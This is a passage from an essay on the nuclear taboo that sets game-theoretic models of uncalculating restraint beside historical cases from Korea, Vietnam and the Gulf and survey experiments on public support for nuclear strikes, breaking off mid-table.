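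The assumption can be relaxed so that player 2 notices only some of the times that player 1 opens an envelope. With the same numbers, player 1 does better to leave the envelopes shut if player 2 notices at least 28 percent of the time. Below that, player 1 does better to look in secret, cooperate when the temptation is low and defect when it is 20. But player 2 has to detect deliberation, which leaves far less trace than a weapons test.

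Experiments offer limited support for the idea that not looking at the costs is a useful signal. In *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, some participants decided whether to help someone and could first check what it would cost them. Those who helped then played a game in which an observer entrusted money to them. Helpers who had not checked the cost returned 48.7 percent of it on average, compared with 43.5 percent for those who had. The difference is real but small, as returns varied much more within each group than between the two. *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of repeated experiments, records that in 2024 Holzmeister and colleagues tried and failed to replicate an influential earlier study of the same idea.

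Hoffman and colleagues suggest that anger is a way of punishing without weighing the downsides. This would make threats more believable, and agreements between states badly need believable threats. But the title of the later experiments indicates that, unlike helpers, people who punished this way did not turn out to be more trustworthy.

### When thinking about it is itself an offense

In the envelope game, looking harms a player because their partner leaves. Other economists place the harm within the person or the group. Fershtman, Gneezy and Hoffman (2011), in *Taboos and Identity*, define a taboo as an unthinkable action, one that people are punished for even considering. The taboo is part of a person's identity, for example as a member of a religion or a profession. Considering the forbidden act makes it one of the person's options and reveals what they could gain from it, but it also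 hurts them because it goes against their identity.

The more members of the group obey the taboo, the stronger it is and the more it hurts to go against it. In Fershtman, Gneezy and Hoffman's earlier version, *Taboos* (2008), the taboo's strength depends specifically on how many people obey without considering a violation at all. Someone who considers a violation and then decides to obey therefore weakens the taboo a little.

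A toy example, much simpler than their model, shows what this can lead to. Suppose that when everyone else obeys without thinking, the most sensitive person feels 10 units of discomfort at thinking about the act. The discomfort falls evenly from the most sensitive person to the least sensitive, who feels none. Each person's discomfort is also proportional to the share of others who obey without thinking. Each person expects to gain g by thinking it over, and does so if g is greater than their discomfort.

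When g, the benefits of the act, is 1.6, the taboo can settle with 80 percent of people obeying without thinking. The figure is 60 percent when g is 2.4 and 50 percent when it is 2.5. Above 2.5, no share above zero is stable, because each person who starts to think about the act makes it easier for the next, until everyone is thinking about it. A small rise in g from 2.5 to 2.6 therefore cuts the share who obey without thinking from 50 percent to zero.

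The numbers are invented, but the feedback behind them is in the original model, and Fershtman and colleagues show in the 2008 version that a taboo can disappear when the private benefits of breaking it change. In a separate paper on how norms change, Fershtman argues that a crisis can have the same effect by changing people's attitudes. Compliance with other rules can also collapse suddenly. Crokidakis (2026) lists this among the common patterns of rule-following in whole societies, along with compliance that stays at a middle level for a long time. If taboos on technology work like this, restraint could hold firmly for a long time and then end with little warning.

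People can also escape a taboo by adopting a different identity. In a model by Fershtman and colleagues, individuals choose among identities that carry different taboos, and under some conditions several identities coexist. The equivalent for states might be a government that stops caring whether others consider it a responsible power and starts to think of itself as a revolutionary one.

*Identity, Morals, and Taboos* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2011) explains how a taboo on thoughts can hold when nobody else is watching. In its model, people are unsure what they really value and infer it from their past actions. Someone who believes that a friendship is beyond price benefits from that belief. Working out how much money it would take for them to betray the friend would damage the belief, even if they then refused the money, because they would remember having made the calculation. If offers worth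 taking are rare, knowing the price is of little use, so it makes sense not to work it out.

In this account the audience is one's own later self, so secrecy does not get around the taboo. A government might have a similar reason to avoid studying a forbidden option. Later officials who find such a study in the files learn that their predecessors thought the option worth studying, and they may conclude that their country never regarded it as unthinkable. The protection is again limited, because knowing what is on offer becomes more useful as good offers become more common, and at some point it is worth more than keeping the belief.

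### Whether this is only payoffs again

A payoff theorist can fairly object that all of these models still explain restraint by payoffs, since each condition compares gains with losses. A player who keeps the envelope shut because opening it would drive away a valuable partner is being prudent, if slightly indirectly. On this view, people who have "internalized" a norm have simply calculated their payoffs over a longer period.

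Hoffman and colleagues answer that the calculations explain why a disposition exists, not what a person who has it is thinking. People like sugar because ancestors who liked it got more calories, but that isn't what they think about when they eat cake. Similarly, someone may find it disgusting to put a price on a child without knowing, or caring, that others trust people who feel this way. They even say that authentic altruism is possible, since an altruist attends only to the good of others, even though altruism persists because it earns trust.

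To back this up, they simulated two populations, one for each role in the game, whose members don't calculate. A strategy simply spreads when it earns more than the others. The populations settled into one of three patterns: everyone in player 1's role defects, everyone in that role cooperates without looking, or lookers and non-lookers mix and all cooperate. Each pattern was stable under the same conditions that make it an equilibrium for calculating players. In Hilbe and colleagues' single-round game, cooperation without looking also emerged among players who copied others who were doing better, even though everyone defected at the start.

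The reply seems right to me as a matter of psychology, but it gives up more than it may appear to.

A disposition to refuse to weigh the benefits, if it survives because it is advantageous, will tend to die out once it no longer is, so payoffs still limit restraint in the long run. The disposition does change how restraint fails and how quickly. A calculating state should give way as soon as a single temptation exceeds the value of the agreement, while a state with the disposition should hold out until the average temptation has risen and the disposition has had time to wear off.

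How long that takes depends on how strong selection is, and selection among states is weak. The simulations need many players, frequent rounds and steady replacement of the unsuccessful. There are fewer than 200 states, they rarely disappear, and a temptation to use a terrible weapon may come up once in a generation. So we can't assume that states acquired the disposition this way. If they have it, they more likely got it from the people who run them, who grew up with moral feelings and then went through professional training. Weak selection also favors the constructivists, because a disposition could last for decades after the payoffs that would justify it are gone.

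The models also take a, b, c and d as given, so Tannenwald's point about constitutive effects applies to them. They allow for a smaller c_h, but they don't show whether a norm made it smaller.

### Whether a state can avoid looking

Not looking is harder for a government than for a person who can leave an envelope shut, because governments employ thousands of planners, intelligence analysts and budget officers to estimate what the country would gain or lose from each option. If not looking meant that no one in the government had ever thought about the forbidden option, hardly any state would qualify.

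A state more plausibly fails to look at the benefits when no official finds it worthwhile to propose the option to the people who decide. The model of Fershtman and colleagues fits this case better than the envelope game does. An official who proposes the unthinkable loses standing among colleagues, and loses more if most of them would never have raised it. Schelling remembered energy analysts who dismissed power from underground thermonuclear explosions without giving an argument, and they seem to have worked among colleagues of this kind.

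An arrangement not to weigh the benefits can fail if one determined adviser reveals them to everybody, and a new government may bring in several such advisers. Advisers can also present the option as something else. Tetlock (2003) reports that people who are outraged by a taboo trade-off often go along with it once someone redescribes it as routine or as a tragic choice. Officials can easily do either, by calling a study of a banned weapon "contingency planning" or calling its use "the only way to save an army".

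Rival governments see little of one another's deliberations, and a desk study is very easy to hide. They may notice later steps, such as a budget line, a training exercise or a test site. A state that wanted credit for not weighing an option's benefits could make such study harder to conceal, for instance by forbidding public money for research on the option and opening the relevant budgets to inspection. This would not show what its leaders were thinking, but it might raise the chance of detection enough to deter secret study.

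Refusing to weigh the benefits can also be a mistake. Hoffman and colleagues argue that bans on taboo trade-offs, such as the ban on euthanasia, are bad for society because their advocates gain trust while the bans harm everyone. The argument is weaker for a technology that could kill millions of bystanders, because restraint protects those bystanders. It still applies to any peaceful benefits that nobody has dared to examine.

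Ideally a state would study the dangers of a technology and ignore its own possible gains. Hoffman and colleagues say that voters want politicians to do something like this, thinking hard about casualties before an invasion but not about their chances of reelection. With weapons, the dangers and the gains are difficult to separate. To protect itself against a rival that might break the rule, a government needs to know what the weapon can do and how much the rival would gain from using it. That also gives it a good estimate of what it would gain itself.

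## The nuclear taboo and the rival explanations of non-use

American officials in the 1950s knew what they might gain from nuclear weapons, because they had studied the targets, compared the costs and written the weapons into their war plans. The United States still did not use them. Tannenwald, whose history of these decisions makes the fullest case for a nuclear taboo, argues that the taboo is needed to explain this pattern, but does not claim that it explains most of it. Skeptics think that fear of retaliation, the weapons' limited military value and fear of setting a precedent are enough to explain non-use.

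### How the taboo formed

In a survey taken soon after the Second World War, about 86 percent of Americans approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Firebombs had already killed 80,000 to 100,000 people in Tokyo in March 1945, so the atomic bomb seemed similar to what had come before. By 1994 approval had fallen to slightly more than half. Tannenwald attributes the change in attitudes to public pressure, efforts by states to discredit a rival's weapon, the choices of individual leaders, and repeated non-use.

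Public pressure came late, as most Americans worried little about the bomb until the hydrogen bomb tests of the mid-1950s spread radioactive fallout around the world. By 1953, scientists had found strontium-90, which can cause cancer, in animal bones and milk products. Campaigners used such findings to present nuclear weapons as more like poison than explosives. The US government had feared this comparison since 1945, when the War Department ran a publicity campaign to play down reports of radiation deaths from Japan. From the mid-1950s, most Americans told pollsters that their country should not use nuclear weapons first, well before most of their leaders thought so.

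The Soviet Union had a strategic reason to encourage this feeling. It had the larger conventional army, while the United States relied more on nuclear weapons, so a ban on their use would have weakened the United States more. In 1950 the communist-led World Peace Council launched the Stockholm petition to prohibit nuclear weapons, and 500 million people signed it. China's leaders promoted the petition, hoping to keep the United States from using nuclear weapons in Korea. US officials called the campaign propaganda, and much of it was, but it also matched what Western campaigners and many non-nuclear governments believed.

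The United Nations' category of "weapons of mass destruction" grew out of a phrase that Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research for the US government, drafted in 1945. Bush later wrote that he had mainly meant biological weapons. The UN's 1948 definition put atomic weapons in the same class as lethal chemical and biological ones, and others used the language Bush had supplied to stigmatize his own country's main weapon.

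President Truman mattered more than any other individual leader. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, he ordered a halt to further atomic attacks, telling his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1946 he gave custody of the bombs to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and kept the decision to use them for the president alone. He explained that the bomb was not a military weapon because it killed women, children and unarmed people. His record is mixed, however, because he also started the buildup that put nuclear weapons at the center of American defense.

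Each war that ended without nuclear use also made any later use look more like a break with custom. Some officers expected this. General Kenneth Nichols, one of the Pentagon's chief authorities on nuclear weapons, wanted to use them in Korea partly to show that the United States was willing to use any weapon it had.

The Eisenhower administration tried to reverse the process. In October 1953 it adopted a policy of treating nuclear weapons as available for use like other munitions, and in December 1954 NATO accepted that it might use small ones first against a Soviet conventional attack. Dulles campaigned for years against what he called the "false distinction" between nuclear and conventional weapons. By 1958 Eisenhower was telling him that as much as two-thirds of world opinion and half of American opinion opposed their policy. That year the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended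 nuclear tests.

This failure is good evidence against the view that international norms simply express the interests of the strongest states, because the strongest state promoted the opposite norm heavily and failed to establish it. It is much weaker evidence that leaders had internalized the taboo, since Tannenwald says that Eisenhower and Dulles gave way to public opinion without sharing it. She also thinks the taboo might never have developed if Eisenhower had been president before Truman. If she is right, the nuclear case shows that a taboo can form around a very useful weapon, but it is little guide to how often that will happen.

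### Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf

Fear of retaliation easily explains why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other with nuclear weapons once both could strike back. Tannenwald therefore examines American decisions in wars against enemies that had no such weapons, to find out whether anything else discouraged the use of nuclear weapons.

The Korean War began in June 1950, and China's entry that autumn threatened the American-led forces with disaster. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949 but had little ability to strike the United States. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave Truman military reasons for holding back. They had a small stockpile that they might need in Europe, they saw few useful targets in Korea, and they thought a bomb that failed to decide the war would be less frightening afterwards. In November a State Department official raised a different problem,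 writing that even if atomic bombing had the same military results as conventional bombing, its effect on world opinion would be "vastly different".

When Eisenhower took office in January 1953, the stockpile had grown to 1,187 bombs, from 250 in 1949. Seven times that spring, his National Security Council discussed using them. Eisenhower suggested a target, argued that the bombs were cheaper than conventional munitions, and agreed with Dulles that the "tabu" on them would have to be destroyed. In May the council approved a plan for a major attack on China, including the use of atomic weapons, if the peace talks broke down. A few weeks later the Chinese accepted terms.

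The records of these meetings are strong evidence that a norm existed and that breaking it carried a penalty. They do not show a taboo in the strict sense, since Eisenhower and Dulles named the prohibition, weighed it and approved a plan to override it. In the repeated game, the norm was a penalty k that lowered the temptation without removing it. Tannenwald accepts most of this. She attributes the outcome partly to China's decision to settle, and says that the taboo kept leaders from resorting to the bomb casually and gave them more time.

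Vietnam is a harder test, because the United States lost the war without using its nuclear weapons. Small nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges, railways and airfields. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later thought that using them this way might have killed fewer people than the war did. He also recalled that fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear reply played very little part in the decision not to use them.

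Officials in the Johnson administration hardly discussed using nuclear weapons in Vietnam. In September 1967 the deputy to Johnson's national security adviser drew up seven ways to speed up the war. The last, which he marked "virtually unthinkable", was to create a wasteland in part of North Vietnam with low-yield nuclear weapons. In early 1968 the siege of the marine base at Khe Sanh led the American commander, General William Westmoreland, to set up a secret study of nuclear options. Washington quickly shut it down for fear of a leak. This suggests that officials were concerned about the public's reaction as much as they believed that using nuclear weapons was wrong.

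In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, described some hypothetical weapons to planners at the State Department. In one, a nuclear explosion above the battlefield would drive metal projectiles into the target, which would suffer only conventional damage. In another, the explosion would take place in the United States. The planners rejected all of them. Cohen concluded that they objected to setting off a nuclear explosive in war, wherever it exploded and whatever it did to the target.

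The refusal in Cohen's story sounds like a taboo, and Tannenwald reads it as one. But Schelling's focal point would also explain it, because a planner who cared only about escalation would refuse an exception that blurred the line. The story is strong evidence against the idea that officials judged nuclear weapons by the damage they would do, but it helps much less in deciding between a taboo and a convention.

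President Nixon, by contrast, was willing to consider using nuclear weapons. In 1969 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, and a few aides planned Operation Duck Hook, a massive assault on North Vietnam that included a possible nuclear strike on its supply routes. Nixon canceled it after huge antiwar protests that October. Tannenwald thinks Nixon would probably have used small nuclear weapons if he could have kept their use secret. The norm therefore restrained both administrations during the Vietnam War, but for different reasons.

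Much of the evidence of real conviction comes from memoirs and interviews given decades later. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense under Kennedy and Johnson, insisted in 1997 that world opinion had nothing to do with the decision not to use nuclear weapons, and that using them had been neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable. Tannenwald finds his claim about world opinion implausible. Former officials also have reason to remember their restraint as moral. The minutes of 1953 and the memo of 1967 deserve more weight, and they contain more about what others would think, or what was unthinkable, than about what was wrong.

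By the 1991 Gulf War, American officials hardly discussed using nuclear weapons. The United States and its allies had nearly a thousand of them on ships in the region, and the desert offered military targets far from civilians. Yet the American command's war plans contained no nuclear options, and one Pentagon official said that the weapons "were not part of our mindset". By itself, this is weak evidence of a taboo, because the coalition expected to win with conventional forces. Tannenwald answers that the taboo had helped to produce those forces. That is plausible, but once the Soviet Union could strike back, a government guided only by prudence would also have wanted strong conventional forces.

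A more telling case is President George H. W. Bush's private decision in December 1990 not to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Iraq attacked American troops with chemical ones. American officials still made vague nuclear threats during the crisis. Bush's government evidently wanted Iraq to fear the bomb even after he had ruled out using it.

### What the rival explanations can account for

Deterrence can protect a country without nuclear weapons if it has an ally that has them. In Vietnam, American leaders worried that escalation would bring in China and that they might then have to use nuclear weapons first, with unpredictable results. The Joint Chiefs thought this risk much lower than civilian leaders did, so it would be hard to explain all of American restraint there by deterrence.

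Deterrence is also hard to reconcile with attacks on nuclear states by non-nuclear ones. Paul (1995), in *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation*, lists five cases in which non-nuclear states started such wars or attacks, including the Egyptian and Syrian offensives against Israel in 1973 and Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands, a British territory, in 1982. The attackers may have counted on a taboo, but they may equally have reasoned that nobody would use a nuclear weapon over a few islands because the response would be out of proportion to the stakes.

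The argument from military value is stronger for Korea than for Vietnam, but people's judgments of the bomb's usefulness tended to follow their views on whether to use it. Officers who wanted to use it in Korea saw plenty of targets, while those who opposed it saw few. Hardly anyone saw good targets and still argued against bombing them. In 1951 a research group from Johns Hopkins University reported many large targets but found American forces badly prepared to strike them. Tannenwald suggests that Truman's distaste for the weapon had slowed that preparation. If she is right, some of the "purely military" obstacles came from the norm. The evidence fits her suggestion but doesn't establish it, since any army would have needed time to learn to use so new a weapon.

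Fear of precedent is the most serious rival. A state that uses a nuclear weapon today makes it easier for others to use one tomorrow, perhaps against that state, so it may hold back even from a war it could win. The political scientist Scott Sagan explains non-use this way and prefers the term "tradition", and T. V. Paul's account is similar. As Goddard and Larkin describe it, such a tradition is a shared habit of treating nuclear weapons differently, along with an understanding that breaking the habit would have serious consequences, and it doesn't require anyone to believe that using the weapon is wrong.

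This explanation fits the early years poorly. Tannenwald finds little sign in the records of the Korean War that American leaders worried about showing the world that nuclear weapons were usable. That concern grew in the 1960s, when more states seemed likely to acquire nuclear weapons. By then both this explanation and the taboo predict restraint, and a leader who says "we must not be the ones to break this" could be expressing either the taboo or a concern about precedent.

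The two accounts imply different outcomes after a violation. A tradition that rests on reciprocity ends when someone breaks it, but people can go on holding a taboo, and may hold it more firmly after seeing what the violation did. Tannenwald compares the taboo on pedophilia, which survived the revelation of many offenses by Catholic priests. She concedes that the nuclear taboo is more fragile, because a nuclear attack would be impossible to hide, few states exist to uphold the prohibition, and even a limited use might make later uses look legitimate. That concession makes her taboo much like Paul's tradition. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the difference between the two remains untested. The norm against poison gas offers a better test because it has been broken several times.

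### Five mechanisms and one new kind of weapon

Goddard and Larkin argue in *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2025) that sorting explanations of non-use into "rational" and "normative" hides disagreements within each group. They separate five mechanisms and ask what each implies for precise, low-yield nuclear weapons.

Newer nuclear weapons can be much more accurate and much less powerful than older ones. The Minuteman III, the main American land-based missile, carries a 300-kiloton warhead, and half of such warheads would be expected to land within 120 to 200 meters of the target. The B61-12 bomb can be set to a yield as low as 0.3 kilotons, and half may land within five meters. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate that an American strike on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people with Minuteman missiles but perhaps as few as 700 with precision weapons. The estimate assumes that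 the weapons explode in the air, which causes less fallout. They also stress that even a small nuclear weapon would be devastating in a city.

| Mechanism | Why a state holds back | Expected effect of precision weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | Retaliation would do unbearable damage | Use becomes more likely, as both sides expect less damage |
| Credibility | The other side would really retaliate | Use becomes less likely, as threats are easier to believe |
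| Taboo | Any use of a nuclear weapon is wrong | Little change |
| Protection of civilians | The weapons kill too many civilians | Use becomes more likely, as fewer civilians would die |
| Contestation | The norm's defenders are winning the argument | Depends on who wins the new argument |

The strength of deterrence is roughly the damage a state would suffer from retaliation, D, multiplied by the chance p that its enemy would retaliate. Smaller weapons reduce D but may raise p by making the threat more credible. Suppose that retaliation with large weapons would do 1,000 units of damage, but that an enemy afraid of starting a general war would carry it out only 2 percent of the time. The expected loss is 20. Small weapons that reduce D to 50 would weaken deterrence if they raised p to 30 percent, for an expected loss of 15, but strengthen it if they raised p to 50 percent, for an expected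 loss of 25. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real p, which helps explain why the argument has lasted since the 1950s. Jim Mattis, then the US secretary of defense, made the case for credibility in 2018, arguing that the United States needed to be able to answer a small nuclear attack in kind. James Cartwright, a retired general who had commanded the country's nuclear forces, had conceded a year earlier that precision might make the weapons more usable.

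The moral mechanisms also differ over small nuclear weapons. Someone who objects to nuclear weapons because they slaughter civilians has less to object to when the expected deaths fall from millions to hundreds, while someone who holds a taboo still objects to a 0.3-kiloton bomb.

The neutron bomb provided the one fairly direct test of whether the taboo or concern for civilians better explains opposition to nuclear weapons. In 1977 and 1978 the United States considered building this small weapon, which had reduced blast and heat but more radiation. In principle it could satisfy the traditional rules of just war. The public outcry was still enormous, partly because people feared that a more usable bomb would blur the line between nuclear and conventional war, and President Carter did not put it into production. Tannenwald attributes this to the taboo, which does fit the episode much better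 than concern for civilians. But a bomb designed to kill by radiation was also unusually easy to hate, and more recent survey experiments have often found the public more willing than this episode suggests to accept nuclear use for military advantage.

Contestation, unlike the other four mechanisms, yields no forecast. Its proponents expect people to argue over which norm applies and to change the norms in the process. Goddard and Larkin point to targeted killing, where accurate drones let governments present what had looked like assassination as self-defense that spared bystanders. Something similar could happen with nuclear weapons. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, a coalition that promoted a treaty banning them, calls them the most "inhumane and indiscriminate weapons ever created". Advocates of precision can reply that their weapons are neither inhumane nor indiscriminate.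 When American Catholic bishops condemned nuclear deterrence in the 1980s for relying on mass slaughter, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter answered this way and called for more precise weapons.

The contestation account is hard to test because it is compatible with almost any outcome, but it is useful in practice for showing where a norm is vulnerable. If campaigners base the nuclear taboo on the number of civilian deaths, engineers can weaken that reason by designing bombs that kill fewer civilians. Campaigners who rely instead on the bright line between nuclear and conventional weapons have to explain why the line should matter when a particular bomb would kill few people.

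### A prohibition on use alone

The taboo never stopped states from building nuclear weapons. The world had nearly 70,000 at the height of the arms race in the 1980s, and the prohibition on using them had strengthened as the arsenals grew. India spent years condemning the weapons as immoral, tested its own in 1998, and the next year announced that it would never use them first.

Critics reasonably ask how something can be taboo when governments train people to do it. Tannenwald replies that prohibitions develop gradually, and that nuclear use has become unthinkable for most purposes short of a last resort. Deterrence also gives states a reason to keep the prohibition from becoming absolute, because a state that was visibly unwilling to use its weapons would deter nobody. In the 1960s, McNamara and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, both privately opposed using nuclear weapons first, while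 their government officially threatened to do so in defense of Europe.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states supported in 2017, was meant to extend the stigma against using nuclear weapons to possessing them. Seventy states had ratified it when Goddard and Larkin wrote. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so the treaty has not yet restrained any government that would have to give anything up.

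### Threats and open debate, 2022 to 2026

Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, President Vladimir Putin has used nuclear threats to discourage American and European support for Ukraine. These threats can deter only if someone believes them. Putin has warned that Russia would use nuclear weapons to protect its existence, sovereignty and independence. He is claiming an exception for national survival, as governments do when they expect to have to justify themselves. In 1996 the World Court left open whether nuclear use might be lawful in such a case.

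President Donald Trump's threat against Iran is harder to classify. On April 7, 2026, hours before his deadline for a deal over the Strait of Hormuz, he wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight", but his post named no weapon (reproduced by a forum moderator in *Trump's April Truth Social post*, 2026). He had also reportedly threatened to destroy Iran's bridges and power plants, which would not require nuclear weapons (WPS News, *Trump's Iran Threat Sparks Fresh Questions About His Fitness for Office*, 2026). In September he told the United Nations that he faced a "big decision" between making a deal with Iran and annihilating it (News From The States, *'Drive them into hell'*, 2026).

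Many people took the April post as a threat of mass destruction, but we can learn little about the nuclear taboo in particular from their objections. Pope Leo called the threat against the Iranian people "truly unacceptable". Hughes and Kuznick (2026), in *Trump's Threats to Annihilate Iran*, condemned the repeated threats as immoral and illegal, since deliberately killing civilians is a war crime. Both objections would apply equally to an attack with conventional bombs. In Goddard and Larkin's terms, they are appeals to the protection of civilians.

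Bush's conduct in 1990 and 1991 is a reason not to infer intentions from threats like these. His officials hinted at nuclear use after he had privately ruled it out, and a president could just as easily stay quiet while planning it. Still, Tannenwald warned in 2005 that the taboo could weaken if nuclear states relied on threats as an instrument of policy or talked loosely about the weapons' usefulness. That worry is sensible, but the Cold War is a partial counterexample, because the taboo formed even though American and Soviet leaders made more nuclear threats in the 1940s and 1950s than they did later.

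In Japan the argument concerns possession. The country's Three Non-Nuclear Principles bar it from possessing or producing nuclear weapons or allowing them onto its territory. *Japan's nuclear ambition* (Zhou, 2026), a hostile column from Chinese state media, dates the current push to July 17, when Defense Minister Shinjiro Koizumi said that Japan must discuss its security policy "without any taboos". He repeated the point at NATO headquarters five days later. Xinhua's *Japan defense chief renews calls for debate on reviewing non-nuclear principles* (2026) reports that he again called for a review of the principles on November 3, and cites Japanese reports that the government may change their wording by the end of the year.

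Koizumi has asked for a debate about Japan's non-nuclear principles, but he has not proposed acquiring or using a nuclear weapon. Japan could even allow American nuclear weapons on its soil without weakening the taboo on using them. It has long opposed nuclear weapons while relying on American ones for protection, a position Zhou attacks in the Straits Times column *Japan's nuclear doublethink is getting harder to defend* (2026). The column is an example of Tannenwald's second pathway, in which a state tries to discredit a weapon that would strengthen its rival.

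Like Dulles in 1953, Koizumi is complaining of a taboo that other people hold. Dulles was speaking privately about a restraint on using the bomb, while Koizumi is publicly challenging a restraint on discussing it, the part of a taboo that keeps people from weighing the benefits at all. Nearly four months after his first remarks, he was still defense minister and still making them, so raising the subject in Japan cannot do a politician much harm.

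## Experiments on whether the nuclear taboo outweighs military advantage

Each war since 1945 happened only once, so historians can't find out what American presidents would have done if nuclear weapons had offered a larger military advantage. Survey researchers can test a similar question on the public. They invent a war, vary the advantage that a nuclear strike would bring, and show each version to a different group of people. If people hold a taboo and refuse to consider the strike, support should stay near zero however large the advantage, but if they weigh the strike's benefits against its harms, support should rise with the advantage.

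In most of these experiments, support for using nuclear weapons rises when they offer a military advantage. Many people still refuse to support their use, and how many depends a great deal on the other options researchers offer.

### Raising the advantage of a nuclear strike

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans about a strike on an al-Qaeda laboratory that was building an atomic bomb, and varied how likely a nuclear or a conventional strike was to destroy it. People were much more willing to use nuclear weapons when these were more likely to succeed than conventional ones. Press and colleagues concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons, with few characteristics of a taboo.

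The people who still objected seem to have mainly feared setting a precedent that other states might follow against the United States or its allies. This is a far-sighted calculation, and it matches Sagan's own explanation of why leaders have held back.

Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, asked Americans about an updated version of the choice Truman faced in 1945. In their scenario, the United States is fighting a ground war in Iran that it expects to win, but 20,000 American soldiers would die in the process. A nuclear strike on an Iranian city would end the war sooner and spare them. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) reports that a majority of Americans backed the strike even if it would kill 2 million Iranian civilians, or 100 for each soldier saved.

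*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic and colleagues, 2026) used the same war but varied how many soldiers the strike would save. The study surveyed 2,957 Americans in autumn 2024. Some read a news article that mentioned no American deaths, while others read that continuing the ground war would kill 100, 1,000, 8,000, 20,000 or 40,000 American soldiers. The strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians in half the versions and 2 million in the rest.

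Support for a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 people rose from 13.8 percent when the article mentioned no American deaths to 50 percent when it projected 40,000 American deaths. Support for a strike that would kill 2 million rose from 14.8 to 35.9 percent. With only 100 soldiers at risk, more than a fifth of people preferred a nuclear strike, and the share differed little between the two death tolls.

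The payoff-based account predicts this increase, which is hard to reconcile with a taboo that most people hold. However, people did not weigh the benefits very consistently. Support was lower for a strike that would save 8,000 soldiers by cutting losses from 20,000 to 12,000 than for one that would save the same number by cutting losses from 8,000 to zero.

Half the respondents still rejected the smaller strike when 40,000 soldiers were at stake, but they may not have held a taboo. The strike killed more people than it saved in every version, so someone who only counted lives would also have rejected it. We can infer from the experiment that supporters have no taboo, but not much about why opponents refused. Opponents' written comments included moral objections to killing civilians, fear of a wider nuclear war and worry about how the world would react.

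The 35.9 percent is also well below the majority that Sagan and Valentino found in a scenario with half as many soldiers at risk. The norm may have strengthened since 2017, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different samples, and Slovic and colleagues recruited equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

### Approval when another country strikes

American officials in Korea and Vietnam worried about what foreigners would think of a nuclear attack. In *When Foreign Countries Push the Button*, Schwartz (2024) ran four survey experiments to test whether they were right to worry, varying which country carried out the strike. He ran three in the United States and one in India in 2021, each with about 650 to 900 people.

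Three of the four experiments used a version of the laboratory scenario, in which a nuclear strike destroys a terrorist group's underground atomic weapons lab and unintentionally kills 1,000 civilians. The fourth used the war with Iran, in which the strike deliberately kills 100,000 civilians after Iran's nuclear facilities have been destroyed. The approval rates in the first three experiments were as follows:

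| Respondents and target | Own country strikes | Ally or partner strikes | Another country strikes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Americans, terrorist lab | 53.8% | France, 54.3% | Pakistan, about 44%; Russia, about 40% |
| Americans, Iranian city | 53.7% | Israel, 48.9% | Not asked |
| Indians, terrorist lab | 55.7% | United States, 54.5% | Pakistan, about 37% |

Before collecting any data, Schwartz predicted that people would judge a nuclear strike by an ally more harshly than one by their own government. He found no significant difference. People were less willing to approve of a strike by a country outside their alliances, but about two in five Americans approved even when Russia carried it out.

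In the fourth experiment, some respondents read instead about a conventional strike with the same target and the same civilian deaths. Among Americans, 72.8 percent approved of a conventional strike by the United States and 62.9 percent approved of a nuclear one, so using a nuclear weapon lowered approval by about ten points. When Russia was the attacker, it lowered approval by only two or three points, because Americans disliked the conventional strike nearly as much. They seem to have cared more about who was attacking than about which weapon was used.

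These results are strong evidence against a near-universal taboo, but they don't show that people want nuclear weapons used. Some people evidently go along with a decision they would not have made. In the Iranian case, Schwartz asked people how they would feel if the government had already decided to strike, and 53.7 percent approved. Only 40.1 percent preferred the strike to continuing the ground war, and only about a third preferred it to withdrawing from Iran.

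Schwartz treats 50 percent approval as the line between a weak norm and a strong one, though he admits that any line is subjective. Breaking a norm that half the voters hold could still hurt an elected leader politically. In a shorter account, *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth* (2024), he accepts that a weaker norm exists. His scenarios emphasized the benefits of striking and included only targets that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, yet a large share of people still objected.

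### Evidence of a stronger aversion

Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, objected that Sagan and Valentino had given people an unrealistic choice between a nuclear strike and a ground war with heavy casualties. When they repeated the experiment and reminded people of the ethics and laws of war, support for the strike fell but stayed well above zero. They argued that the original survey measured what people say when nothing prompts them to think about the rules.

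In a real crisis, people would hear arguments from both sides, so in 2025 Sagan and Valentino paired arguments for nuclear use with arguments against it. Counterarguments largely canceled the effect of most messages, according to *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, an account from CISAC, the Stanford research center that Sagan co-directs. The warning that American use would encourage other states to use nuclear weapons had a much larger effect than legal and moral arguments, and it still reduced support after people heard the counterargument.

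So the effect of Carpenter and Montgomery's reminders might not last long in an actual debate. The result also favors the account of non-use as a tradition based on fear of setting a precedent. But someone who already has a firm moral objection would give the same answer before and after hearing the moral case, so a small effect does not show that moral objections are rare.

Allison and colleagues found a much stronger aversion by comparing nuclear weapons with five other kinds. In January 2023 they surveyed 1,046 Americans about a hypothetical conflict in which Japan, an American ally, was fighting China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea. The United States was considering a strike on a munitions factory. The researchers randomly varied each strike's target country, weapon, chance of success and number of deaths to estimate the effect of each separately. Each person rated 20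 strikes on a five-point scale and chose one from each of ten pairs.

| Change to the strike | Effect on approval, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Cyber attack instead of conventional weapons | +0.06 (could be chance) |
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional weapons | −0.24 |
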